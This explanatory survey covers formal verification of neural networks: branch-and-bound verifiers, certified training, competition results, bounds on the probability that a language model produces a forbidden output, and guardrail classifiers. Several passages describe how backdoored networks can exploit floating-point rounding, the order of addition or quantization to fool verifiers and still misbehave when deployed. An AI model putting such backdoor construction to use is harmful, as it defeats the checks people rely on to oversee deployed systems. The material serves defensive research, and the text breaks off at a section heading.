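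A verifier can also split the ranges of the inputs, which works well for networks with few inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu. In the small example, however, a verifier that used only intervals would never finish splitting. On the square where both inputs run from 0 to h, intervals give a lower limit of −h, which approaches 0 as the square shrinks but never reaches it.

The leading verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, adds two kinds of adjustable number to these methods. The alphas are the slopes of the lines that bound ReLU nodes from below, which the verifier tunes by gradient methods to tighten the bound. The betas are multipliers that bring the condition from each split into the bound. Suppose we want to prove that f never exceeds 2x₂. In the case where x₁ − x₂ is negative, f − 2x₂ equals x₁ − x₂, but a bound that ignores this condition would allow values up to 1. Since x₂ − x₁ is positive in this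 case, adding any positive multiple β of it can only raise the expression, so the result is still an upper bound. With β = 1 the sum is exactly 0, which proves the claim for this case. Calculations like this need no separate simplex run for each case, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle thousands of cases at once.

### Training a network to be verifiable

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on its weights as well as on the function it computes. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but has more nodes whose sign is uncertain. On a 2025 competition benchmark built with ReluSplitter, alpha-beta-CROWN settled 171 of 220 cases, and the next best tool settled 77.

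Certified training adjusts the weights to make the network easier to verify. It takes a small region around each training example, propagates intervals or similar bounds through the network, and lowers the largest error those bounds allow, rather than only the error at the example. Gradient descent can reduce this largest error because it is a function of the weights. The resulting network tends to have tight bounds and to need few splits during verification.

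Adversarial training is a weaker alternative that searches each region for inputs the network gets wrong and trains on those, but it can miss some. The 2025 competition included two small sentence classifiers trained this way, and alpha-beta-CROWN found counterexamples in 647 of 1,080 regions.

Certified training can make a network less accurate, as the two-node example shows. Suppose a weight c multiplies the second node, so that the network computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − c·ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the correct value of c is 1. Intervals give a lower bound of −c, so training that rewards a higher bound pushes c toward 0. At c = 0, intervals prove that the output is never negative, but the network outputs 1 instead of the correct 0 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, quote an assessment that existing methods gain certified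 accuracy "at the cost of drastically reduced standard accuracy on clean inputs", and add that this limits practical use. Developers can give the bound only a small weight in training, such as the 0.01 used for one of the competition's image classifiers.

### Scale and speed in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of an ACAS Xu network and a property. There were more combinations than in 2017 because the competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. Three tools settled all of them, proving the property in 139 cases and refuting it in 47. The whole set therefore took at most six hours, though on much stronger hardware than Reluplex had.

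The table shows how alpha-beta-CROWN, the overall winner, did on networks of different sizes.

| Networks | Number of weights | Cases settled in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

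A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 cases change a single pixel, so most ReLU nodes keep a fixed sign and the verifier has few to split. The alpha-beta-CROWN team itself proposed the tests for the transformers and the two mid-sized groups. It had removed cases that simple bounds could prove, so the scores cover the harder ones.

In 2026 the competition grew to 13 tools and 3,618 cases, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Alpha-beta-CROWN won again. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. Two new ACAS Xu benchmarks require a new specification language that can express properties comparing several runs of a network, or several networks.

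Verifiers are complicated programs and can be wrong. One 2025 benchmark contained 50 cases with hidden counterexamples, so any claim to have proved one had to be false. NeuralSAT, which came second overall that year, reported 12 of the cases as proved, and another tool, CORA, reported 18. One remedy is for the verifier to write out a proof that a separate, more reliable program can check. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2026) work on this approach in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*.

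Memory is another limit, because the standard tools keep all the weights and bounds on a single GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of dividing the work between two GPUs. When they split both the weights and the calculation, peak memory fell by half on a test network with over a billion weights. The bounds were still sound, but on deeper networks they became far too loose to be useful. Splitting only the storage of the weights gave the same bounds as one GPU and saved 34 to 39% of peak memory on wide networks. But during branch and bound, the alphas take up most of the memory, and this method does not divide them. Large language models, which can have hundreds of billions of weights, are still far too large for these complete methods.

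### What the proofs leave out

Each of these proofs covers one property on one region of inputs, and a true property may have little bearing on safe flight. In property 3, the two aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second from at most 1,800 feet away. If they are at the same altitude, they meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn changes the heading by less than 3 degrees in that time. The proof rules out an absurd advisory, but it does not show that any advisory would prevent the collision.

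Safety also depends on a sequence of decisions, because each advisory changes the aircraft's path and therefore the network's next inputs. Katz and colleagues left for future work the task of verifying that following the advisories avoids collisions. In *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference*, Manino (2026) distinguishes closed-loop specifications, which cover the network and the physical system it controls, from open-loop specifications, which cover the network alone. A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, deals with closed-loop behavior, and Sasaki and colleagues describe it in their 2026 report as complementary to VNN-COMP. Even a closed-loop proof needs assumptions about the sensors, the other aircraft and how quickly the aircraft responds.

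Aviation regulators approve a component as part of an aircraft system, for a stated use. Developers of conventional software trace the code back to written requirements, but they cannot do this for a network's individual weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the evidence required instead "learning assurance". It covers the training data, the training process and the behavior of the finished model, including how well it handles new and disturbed inputs.

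Formal verification can supply part of that evidence. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint report on this use in 2023, and Collins contributed a realistic benchmark to the competition. The benchmark's networks estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. The properties require, for example, that small disturbances in the sensor readings change the estimate only a little, and that the estimate stays within an expected range for given readings. Six of the seven tools settled all 62 cases in 2025, and the benchmark was used again in 2026. Collins describes checks of correctness and robustness as a crucial step in showing that a model has no unintended functions. In late 2025, Dolcetti and colleagues were still calling on regulators to require guarantees for machine-learning systems before commercial release, similar to the standards for conventional safety-critical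 software.

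## Bounding the probability that a language model produces a forbidden output

A language model takes a prompt, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. To write a response, software draws a token from these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, until it draws a special end token. One prompt can therefore lead to many responses. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so we usually can't prove that the model never produces a certain output. It is more useful to ask how probable that output is.

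### Why the methods for small networks do not carry over

A robustness proof for an image covers every image within a small distance of it. Text has no comparable neighborhood, because inserting "not" can reverse a request, while a paraphrase can replace every token and keep the meaning. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) calls finding a workable and meaningful neighborhood of token sequences an open problem. In deep transformers, bound propagation also accumulates approximation errors from layer to layer until the ranges it computes are too wide to be useful.

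Trying every input is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten tokens. A black-box verifier sees only the model's outputs on the inputs it tries. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) states without proof that a sound verifier of this kind needs, in the worst case, a number of queries at least proportional to the number of inputs. The reason, which also limits learning from examples, is that another model could give the same outputs on every input the verifier tried and break the property on one it skipped.

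This bound applies to claims about all inputs. A claim about probability can be weaker, because a verifier may leave improbable sequences unresolved and count them as uncertain.

### A tree of continuations

*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that bounds the probability that a language model produces a forbidden output, one prompt at a time. The verifier treats the possible responses as a tree that starts from the empty response and adds one token per branch. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities along its path. One forward pass (a single run of the model) gives the probabilities of all the branches from one point.

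The constraint comes as an oracle, a program that accepts or rejects any complete response. Let P be the total probability of the responses it accepts. BEAVER keeps two bounds on P:

- The lower bound is the total probability of the responses accepted so far.
- The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the responses rejected so far.

Any unresolved sequence could still turn out to be allowed or forbidden, so P always lies between the two bounds. At each step BEAVER expands the most probable unfinished sequence. If no later text can undo a violation, BEAVER can also reject a sequence and all its continuations as soon as the violation appears.

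Suppose a model answers a request to list files by writing a shell command, and the constraint forbids "rm", which deletes files. The first token is "ls" with probability 0.6, "dir" with 0.3 or "rm" with 0.1. The token "&&" adds a second command.

| Forward pass | Sequence expanded | Continuations and their total probabilities | Bounds on P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | "ls" 0.60; "dir" 0.30; "rm" 0.10, rejected | 0 to 0.90 |
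| 2 | "ls" | end 0.48, accepted; "&&" 0.12 | 0.48 to 0.90 |
| 3 | "dir" | end 0.27, accepted; "&&" 0.03 | 0.75 to 0.90 |
| 4 | "ls &&" | "rm" 0.09, rejected; "dir" 0.03 | 0.75 to 0.81 |

Two unfinished sequences remain, each with probability 0.03. BEAVER has verified a prompt to tolerance ε once every unfinished sequence has probability at most ε, so with a tolerance of 0.05 it would stop here. The tolerance applies to each sequence separately, not to their total probability, so the gap between the bounds is 0.06 here and can be far larger when many improbable sequences remain.

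### Why the most probable branch comes first

Suresh and colleagues prove that this order is optimal. Among verifiers that start from the empty tree and expand one unfinished sequence per forward pass, none reaches a given tolerance in fewer passes. The proof rests on the fact that adding a token never raises a sequence's probability. If an unfinished sequence has probability above ε, then so does every shorter sequence it begins with. No verifier can stop while such a sequence is unexpanded, so every verifier must expand all of them, and BEAVER expands these and no others. (The theorem leaves early rejection aside. In the example, early rejection saves at least two passes, for "rm" and "ls && rm".)

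The same reasoning limits the number of passes through the model. The probabilities of all unfinished sequences of a given length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1/ε of them can exceed ε. For responses of up to 32 tokens and a tolerance ε of 0.001, BEAVER needs fewer than 32,000 passes, regardless of vocabulary or model size.

A rule for choosing branches can reach a tolerance quickly without settling prompts quickly. In tests on code written by the model Qwen3-4B, two other rules proved 65 and 73 prompts safe, compared with 54 for BEAVER's rule, but they used 30 to 40% more passes.

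### Five models and 900 prompts

Suresh and colleagues tested five open-weight models on three tasks, with 300 prompts each. Every prompt combined a request with instructions meant to bypass the model's restrictions.

In the privacy task, the oracle rejects any response containing one of 3,294 email addresses from the leaked Enron archive. In the code task, the model continues a C or C++ program from just before a line that a benchmark labels insecure, and the oracle applies that benchmark's 64 rules for detecting insecure code. In the toxicity task, the oracle is the Detoxify classifier. A prompt counts as risky if the upper bound on P is below 0.9, which means the model breaks the constraint more than 10% of the time. It counts as safe if the lower bound is at least 0.9, so a safe prompt can still produce a forbidden output up to 10% of the time. All other prompts count as open.

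| Model | Privacy: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

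BEAVER took an average of 3.5 seconds per prompt on the privacy task and about two minutes per prompt on each of the other tasks. Running 32 prompts at once, it finished all 300 prompts of a task in under 25 minutes on one GPU, or on two GPUs for the largest model. It can handle a model with 70 billion weights because it only runs the network, without analyzing its weights. To save memory, it drops very improbable tokens but counts their probability as unresolved, so the bounds remain sound.

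An obvious alternative to BEAVER is to sample complete responses and add up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as sampling did, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On privacy, the two methods gave nearly the same verdicts, but sampling needed 13 times as many passes because it kept drawing the same few addresses.

Many code prompts stayed open because the unresolved probability was spread over many sequences. For Qwen3-4B, a tolerance of 0.01 took 219 passes per prompt and left an average gap of 0.39 between the bounds. A tolerance of 0.0001 reduced the average gap to 0.15 but took 6,126 passes per prompt, and 99 of the 300 prompts still stayed open.

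### Searching for rare harmful responses

A threshold of 10% is far too high for some harms. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches the same kind of tree only for harmful responses. The method compares the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless responses to find a harmful direction, then favors branches that lie in that direction. This choice of branches is heuristic, but the resulting lower bound is sound because it adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful responses found. A search with a budget of 1,000 tokens was enough to prove that some harmful outputs had a probability of at least about 10⁻⁷ where ordinary sampling found none. Other researchers estimate the probabilities of such rare outputs from the weights.

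The method can prove that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a search with the same limitation. The search gives a lower bound on how often a model reproduces training text almost word for word, and that bound is zero if it finds no match. Suresh and colleagues reimplemented the method of Nazeri and colleagues and found that it proved fewer prompts risky than BEAVER did, but they used a 10% threshold, which does not count the rare events a method finds.

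### Other prompts

BEAVER's guarantee covers all responses to one exact prompt, from fixed weights, at the standard sampling setting (temperature 1). It no longer applies if an attacker changes a single token of the prompt. The tests also cut responses off at 16 or 32 tokens and judged them as if they were complete, so a violation after the cutoff would not count. A forbidden response that the oracle misclassifies counts as acceptable. The method needs the model's next-token probabilities, so it can't be used on most models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface. It also assumes those probabilities are exact, although Suresh and colleagues saw them vary slightly between runs.

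Sampling extends the result to many prompts. If the 300 prompts are random draws from a larger collection, a standard confidence interval bounds the share of that collection that BEAVER would classify as risky. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the privacy collection is risky for every model. The bound does not cover prompts outside the collection, and an attacker can choose the worst prompt.

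*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee that holds for every possible prompt, but it applies to a system built around the language model. The system adds a small "guide" model, which is trained only on text from the intended domain and is not given the prompt. The main model generates a response, and the system returns it only if the main model's probability for it is not too far above the guide's. Otherwise the system tries again, up to T times, and then declines to answer.

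Suppose the rule allows a factor of 10 per token, and the guide gives each token of a 20-token response a probability of 1/100. The guide's probability for the whole response is 10⁻⁴⁰, so the system can return it only if the main model's probability is at most 10²⁰ × 10⁻⁴⁰ = 10⁻²⁰. The chance of returning it over T attempts is therefore at most T × 10⁻²⁰, whatever the prompt. But this bound covers one exact response, and there are far too many forbidden responses to add up their bounds, so Emde and colleagues check a finite sample of them. The guarantee holds only for the combined system.

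### Regions inside a guardrail classifier

Many companies screen prompts and responses with a separate model called a guardrail classifier. Kezins and colleagues trained three, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and tried to prove that each one flags a whole region of toxic text. Token sequences have no useful measure of closeness, so the researchers defined the region in the classifier's last internal representation, a list of numbers it computes from the text. A single output node then turns these numbers into a score that rises with their weighted sum.

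They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting points. The lowest score in a box is always at a corner, and the signs of the weights show which one, so a single calculation gives the exact minimum for the whole box. For example, if the weights are 2 and −1, the first number is between 1 and 2, and the second is between 0 and 3, the smallest weighted sum is 2·1 − 1·3 = −1.

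Every box failed for all three classifiers, and so did sets of smaller boxes around clusters of points. The failure of the single boxes is not very informative, because for each classifier some of the toxic texts used to build the box scored 0.07 or less, well below any threshold in the study. Running the classifier on those texts was enough to show that a box containing them would fail.

A second method fits bell-shaped distributions to the points and computes how much of their probability lies above the threshold. This share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures depend heavily on how well the distributions fit. On 200 test texts, the Llama classifier was right 98.5% of the time and the GPT-2 classifier only 80%.

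The box proofs cover every point in a region of the representation, including points that no text produces. New toxic text can fall outside the region, and in one trial the Llama box contained only 23% of the toxic texts that had not been used to build it. The proofs also cover only the final step, whereas an attacker changes the input text, which passes through the whole network.

### Translating transformers into automata

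Agarwal and colleagues hope to avoid their query bound by translating the model into a form with a known structure. A finite automaton reads a sequence one token at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The sets of sequences that finite automata can recognize are called regular languages, such as the set of all commands that contain "rm". A weighted automaton also attaches numbers to its transitions, which lets it assign a probability to each sequence. Standard algorithms can then use the states to check a whole regular language, even one with infinitely many sequences.

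The translation uses a table with a row for every possible beginning and a column for every possible ending, up to a chosen length. Each entry is the model's output on the two joined. If the table has rank r, meaning that r of its rows can be scaled and added to produce all the others, an automaton with r states can reproduce the model up to the chosen length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even beginnings and endings of at most two tokens give a table of about 10²⁰ entries. The construction covers only transformers with a single attention layer, and Agarwal and colleagues have not tried it on a real model.

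A proof about the automaton applies to the model only to the extent that the two agree. Agarwal and colleagues propose a statistical test that compares samples of the model's output with a known automaton, but the number of samples it needs grows almost as fast as the number of possible sequences. Even when the two agree closely, the model can fail in rare cases. If the differences in probability over all sequences add up to 0.01, the model could produce a forbidden sequence in one of every 200 responses even though the automaton never produces one.

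## Verified networks that fail after rounding or quantization

Most of the verifiers in the earlier sections treat a network as an exact formula, but a computer runs it in rounded arithmetic. A proof about the formula carries over only if rounding cannot push the output past the limit that the property sets. The network with two ReLU nodes that served above to explain branching shows how little this can take. It computes

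f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and the proof established that f is never negative when both inputs are between 0 and 1. At the input (1, 0), f is exactly 0, so the property holds with no margin. If the computer stores the first output weight as 0.99 instead of 1, then f(1, 0) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and the property is false.

The weaker property that f is at least −0.05 would still have held. The first node never exceeds 2 and the second never exceeds 1, so changing each output weight by at most 0.01 changes f by at most 0.03.

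Floating-point rounding is much finer than this. In the 32-bit format, rounding changes the result of one operation by at most about 6 parts in 100 million. Many verifiers ignore such errors, and several research groups have shown how to exploit them to produce false proofs.

### A switch that depends on rounding

In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, neighboring numbers above 2⁵³ are more than 1 apart. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a network built around a node that adds 10¹⁷, −10¹⁷ and 1. The correct sum is 1, which a computer gets if it adds the 1 last. If it first adds 1 to 10¹⁷, the result rounds back to 10¹⁷ and the final sum is 0.

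The network adds the 1 last, and the node works as a switch that the input can turn on or off. MIPVerify, a complete verifier, translates the network into an optimization problem for a general-purpose solver, which may add the terms in another order and then treat the switch as permanently off. Zombori and colleagues tried 8,500 versions of the network with three solvers, and MIPVerify missed the counterexamples every time.

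They then attached the switch to a classifier of handwritten digits. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network replaces its answer with the next digit. That pixel is 0 in every image of the dataset, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.1 can trigger it on any image, so the true error rate under attack is 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the classifier without the backdoor.

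An attacker can avoid a suspicious-looking weight of 10¹⁷ by spreading it over many layers. With 50 extra layers, weights of about 2.1 multiply to 2⁵⁴, and MIPVerify still gave wrong results for such networks almost every time.

In preliminary tests, the attack also worked on the verifiers Neurify and nnenum. RefinePoly, which combines an ordinary solver with a method designed to allow for rounding, wrongly certified 33 of 980 images as safe. ReluVal gave correct answers, but it could run only on the simple switch, not on the digit classifier.

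Zombori and colleagues found a simple defense against this attack: randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion. The digit classifier was just as accurate afterward, but the two huge terms no longer canceled. In about half of cases, this leaves the switch permanently off. In the other half, the switch still works but no longer depends on a rounding error, so the verifier can detect it. In one such case, MIPVerify revealed the backdoor on 98.3% of the test images.

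### False certificates for ordinary networks

Networks that nobody has tampered with can also have false certificates. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained image classifiers in a standard way. They took an image that MIPVerify had certified and darkened it as far as they could without making the proof fail. They then found the permitted change that came closest to altering the label, and tried tiny random variations of it until rounding errors changed the label.

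One experiment used 32 images from each of two datasets and five standard implementations of the same network layers, for 320 cases in total. In 82 of them, a search found an image inside the certified region that the running network classified differently from the original. The Winograd algorithm, which saves time by rearranging the calculation but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. A certificate may therefore hold on one machine and fail on another with the same weights.

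CROWN's looser bounds gave some protection, since it did not certify any of the 32 darkened digit images. But Jia and Rinard could also get a wrong result from CROWN by choosing the weights themselves. To save time, CROWN merges layers when it can prove that the ReLU nodes between them are always active. Merged layers round differently from separate ones. Jia and Rinard built a node that always stays just below its activation threshold in CROWN's calculation, but rounding in the running network switched it on.

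These counterexamples were found near specially darkened images or in specially built networks. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked unaltered test images and ordinary models. They targeted the certified radius, the distance within which no change to the input can change the label. For a linear classifier, which decides by the sign of w·x + b, the radius is |w·x + b| divided by the length of w. If rounding makes the computed radius slightly too large, a counterexample can lie between the true radius and the computed one.

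Jin and colleagues found label-changing images near 9,671 test images for an ordinarily trained network with 100 hidden nodes. They then ran a verifier based on an optimization solver on each test image, out to the exact distance of its label-changing image. The verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of the test images, or 15.8%. For a network with a single hidden node, Beta-CROWN, a component of the competition-winning verifier, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images.

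Part of this effect comes from rounding in the measured distance between the two images. On random linear classifiers, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time when the distance was computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, but only about 5% of the time when a guaranteed upper bound on the distance was used instead. The neural network figures are based on the floating-point distance, so they probably overstate how often certificates would fail if the distance were measured exactly.

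Subtracting a small safety allowance from the radius is unsound because the rounding error depends on the model and the data, and it reached about 1,000 in one artificial example. Jin and colleagues instead propose interval arithmetic that rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. For linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate to zero.

### Triggers in the order of addition

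Outward rounding produces an interval that contains the exact value of a sum and the value a computer gets when it adds in the same order as the verifier. The interval can miss the value that another order produces. Attila Szász and colleagues exploited this in work presented at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) summarizes that work with the following sums.

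| Order of addition | Result in 64-bit arithmetic | Interval with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

A verifier that uses the second order computes an interval containing only 2⁵³ + 2. A machine that uses the first order gets 2⁵³, which is outside that interval. Subtracting 2⁵³ from the sum then gives 0 with the first order and 2 with the second, and this difference can control a switch. A similar detector for precision computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit.

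With such a detector, a network behaves well in the verifier's environment and misbehaves on, for example, a graphics processor that adds in a different order. The attacker doesn't need to control any input. Every supposedly sound verifier the researchers knew of, including those that round outward correctly, gave wrong results for such networks because its proofs covered a different calculation from the one in use. In February 2026, Szász reported that the group was preparing a publication on a verifier it had built, which can handle different orders of addition and bound the errors behind these backdoors.

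### Certificates that allow for rounding

Another kind of certificate uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the input by a distance d changes a quantity by at most L·d. For a classifier, the quantity is the margin, which is the winning class's score minus another class's score. If the margin at an image is greater than L·ε for every other class, no change of size up to ε can alter the label. The network's actual sensitivity is usually lower than L, and this slack may absorb rounding errors.

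Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that a robustness certificate derived in exact arithmetic can be false for the network as it runs in floating point. Murray attacked a certifier that calculated in exact fractions and whose code had a formal proof of correctness, but the networks themselves ran in 32-bit arithmetic. For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for image changes of about two millionths or less. A search at the usual sizes of change found none for any test image.

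Murray then altered the weights so that the network adds 1,000,000 to every node in the last hidden layer and subtracts the effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two steps cancel almost completely, but in rounded arithmetic the large numbers leave errors about a million times as large as before. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs, at least 370 were false.

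A rounded network has no Lipschitz constant, because two almost identical inputs can still give outputs that differ by a whole rounding step. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the exact network and adds allowances for rounding:

1. Start with the margin that the running network gives at the image, and subtract the largest error that rounding could have caused there. The result is a lower limit on the exact margin.
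2. Subtract L·ε. This gives a lower limit on the exact margin for every input within distance ε.
3. Subtract the largest rounding error possible at any of those inputs. This gives a lower limit on the margin of the running network.

If the final number is positive for every other class, the certificate holds for the network as it actually runs. The rounding allowances come from a layer-by-layer calculation that adds each layer's error to the amplified error from earlier layers. The error limit for sums holds for any order of addition, but the theory assumes standard rounding at each operation and does not cover some special-purpose hardware.

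The table shows the share of test inputs that the networks classified correctly and the method certified. The last column also uses measurements that a developer can take from a 64-bit run before deployment.

| Dataset | Ignoring the network's rounding | Allowing for rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
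| HIGGS (particle physics) | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

Most networks lose little. The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the inputs are large compared with the changes the certificate allows, which makes the possible rounding errors large compared with L·ε. The size of the network isn't the cause, since one with the same architecture lost less than a point on handwritten characters.

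Each check takes milliseconds on a laptop. The new method certifies nothing on the deliberately altered networks at the usual sizes of change. It also certifies nothing when the networks run in 16-bit arithmetic, because the worst-case error becomes too large. A proof assistant has checked the theory but not the Python program that applies it.

### Why quantized networks are harder to verify

Quantization saves memory and time by using fewer bits for each number, often 4 to 8. Tesla, for example, designed its Autopilot Hardware 3.0 to run 8-bit networks. According to *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020), a node in such a network multiplies whole-number inputs by whole-number weights, adds the products, drops some of the last binary digits, and clamps the result to a fixed range.

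Quantization turns a ReLU node's two linear pieces into a series of flat steps. A verifier can split an ordinary ReLU node into two linear cases, but an 8-bit node can have up to 256 steps, and splitting on them quickly produces too many cases to check.

Henzinger and colleagues prove that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard for properties that compare outputs bit by bit. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger, so this problem is probably harder than verifying exact ReLU networks, which is NP-complete. But the theorem allows more complicated properties than people usually verify, and its proof uses nodes whose values have an enormous number of bits, so it doesn't show how hard it is to verify ordinary robustness properties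 of 8-bit networks.

*How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) shows that robustness can appear or disappear as the number of bits changes, so verifying a network at two levels of precision does not prove the result for the levels in between. Decimal rounding can have the same effect. Suppose a network must return a positive number for a certain input, and with the original weights it returns 0.54 + 0.54 − 1.06 = 0.02. Rounding the weights to one decimal place gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.1 = −0.1, so the property fails. Rounding them to whole numbers gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the property holds again.

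Quantization helps proofs in one way. Whole-number sums that fit in the available bits are the same in any order of addition, so no trigger can depend on that order. The same is true of the written networks that meet the exactness condition described earlier.

### Guarantees for the quantized network

The most direct remedy is to verify the quantized network itself. Henzinger and colleagues translate every operation into logical formulas about bits and give them to a solver. They first compute the range of values each node can take, and remove the cases for any cutoff that the range shows can't be reached, which happens often. They also reuse calculations. For example, once 3x has been computed, shifting its binary digits one place gives 6x.

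The experiment used a 6-bit digit classifier with 52,650 weights. With the smallest changes to the image, the method settled all 99 cases, compared with 92 for the best earlier method. With the largest changes, it settled 54 of 97, compared with 1. Removing impossible cases helped most. Without that step, the method settled only 88 cases across all sizes of change, down from 318. The networks are very small by current standards.

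A developer can also train the network so that simple bounds are enough to verify it. The certified training described for ordinary networks works here if it computes the ranges using the quantized arithmetic. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so only the ends of each range need to be rounded. If an input is between 5 and 9 and the weight is 3, the product is between 15 and 27, and dropping the last two binary digits leaves a value between 3 and 6.

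The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its slope gives gradient descent no direction. A common workaround rounds the numbers when computing the output but ignores the rounding when computing the slope. This makes training approximate, but the final proof can still be exact because it uses ranges recomputed with the real rounding.

For a network with few inputs, the developer can restrict each input to a finite grid and run the deployed program on every combination. If both inputs of the two-node network have 256 possible values, there are 65,536 pairs, including (1, 0), where the version with the weight 0.99 fails. This check includes every rounding error, provided that the program always calculates in the same way. For a network with five inputs, like those of ACAS Xu, a grid with 256 values per input has about 1.1 trillion points, which would take 13 days to check at a million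 per second. For a 784-pixel image, letting each pixel move up to one step up or down gives about 10³⁷⁴ combinations.

The grid does not help without the enumeration. Both images in each of Murray's counterexamples for the altered networks had ordinary 8-bit pixel values.

### Language models after quantization

These proofs cannot handle large language models, and evidence that such models are safe usually consists of measurements, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses. People often quantize these models to save memory, and a refusal rate measured at full precision may not hold afterwards. Szász notes that quantized models often lose considerable accuracy, and refusals depend on the same weights.

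Quantization also leaves room for manipulation, because many different sets of full-precision weights round to the same quantized weights. Someone who publishes a model can look for a set that behaves well at full precision but badly once quantized, and tests on the published weights would not reveal the difference.

The probability bounds from BEAVER also apply only to the version of the model they were computed for. Softmax makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its score. If quantization changes every score by at most δ, each token's probability changes by a factor of at most e²ᵟ, and the probability of an n-token response changes by a factor of at most e²ⁿᵟ. For 32 tokens and δ = 0.01, this factor is about 1.9, so a proved limit of 1% on forbidden responses would become 1.9%. For δ = 0.1, the factor is about 600, so the new limit would be above 100% and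 rule nothing out.

Even the better figure requires a proof that no score changes by more than 0.01 at any point in any possible response. Rerunning BEAVER on the quantized model is much easier.

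## Fine-tuning and continued training: keeping a proved property through updates

A certificate for one set of weights does not cover the next set. Suppose a developer requires the two-node network from the earlier sections,

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

to return at least −0.1 whenever both inputs are between 0 and 1. The proof that f is never negative settles this with room to spare. Further training then changes the second output weight from −1 to −1.2. At the input (1, 0) both nodes output 1, so f = 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the updated network breaks the requirement.

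Quantization moves each weight by at most a rounding step, but fine-tuning can move it any distance. A developer who wants to keep a proved property can verify it again for the new weights, using the old proof to save time. A stronger approach is to prove the property for a region of weights and keep every update inside that region. The strongest is to use an architecture that has the property whatever its weights are.

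### How fine-tuning weakens safety training

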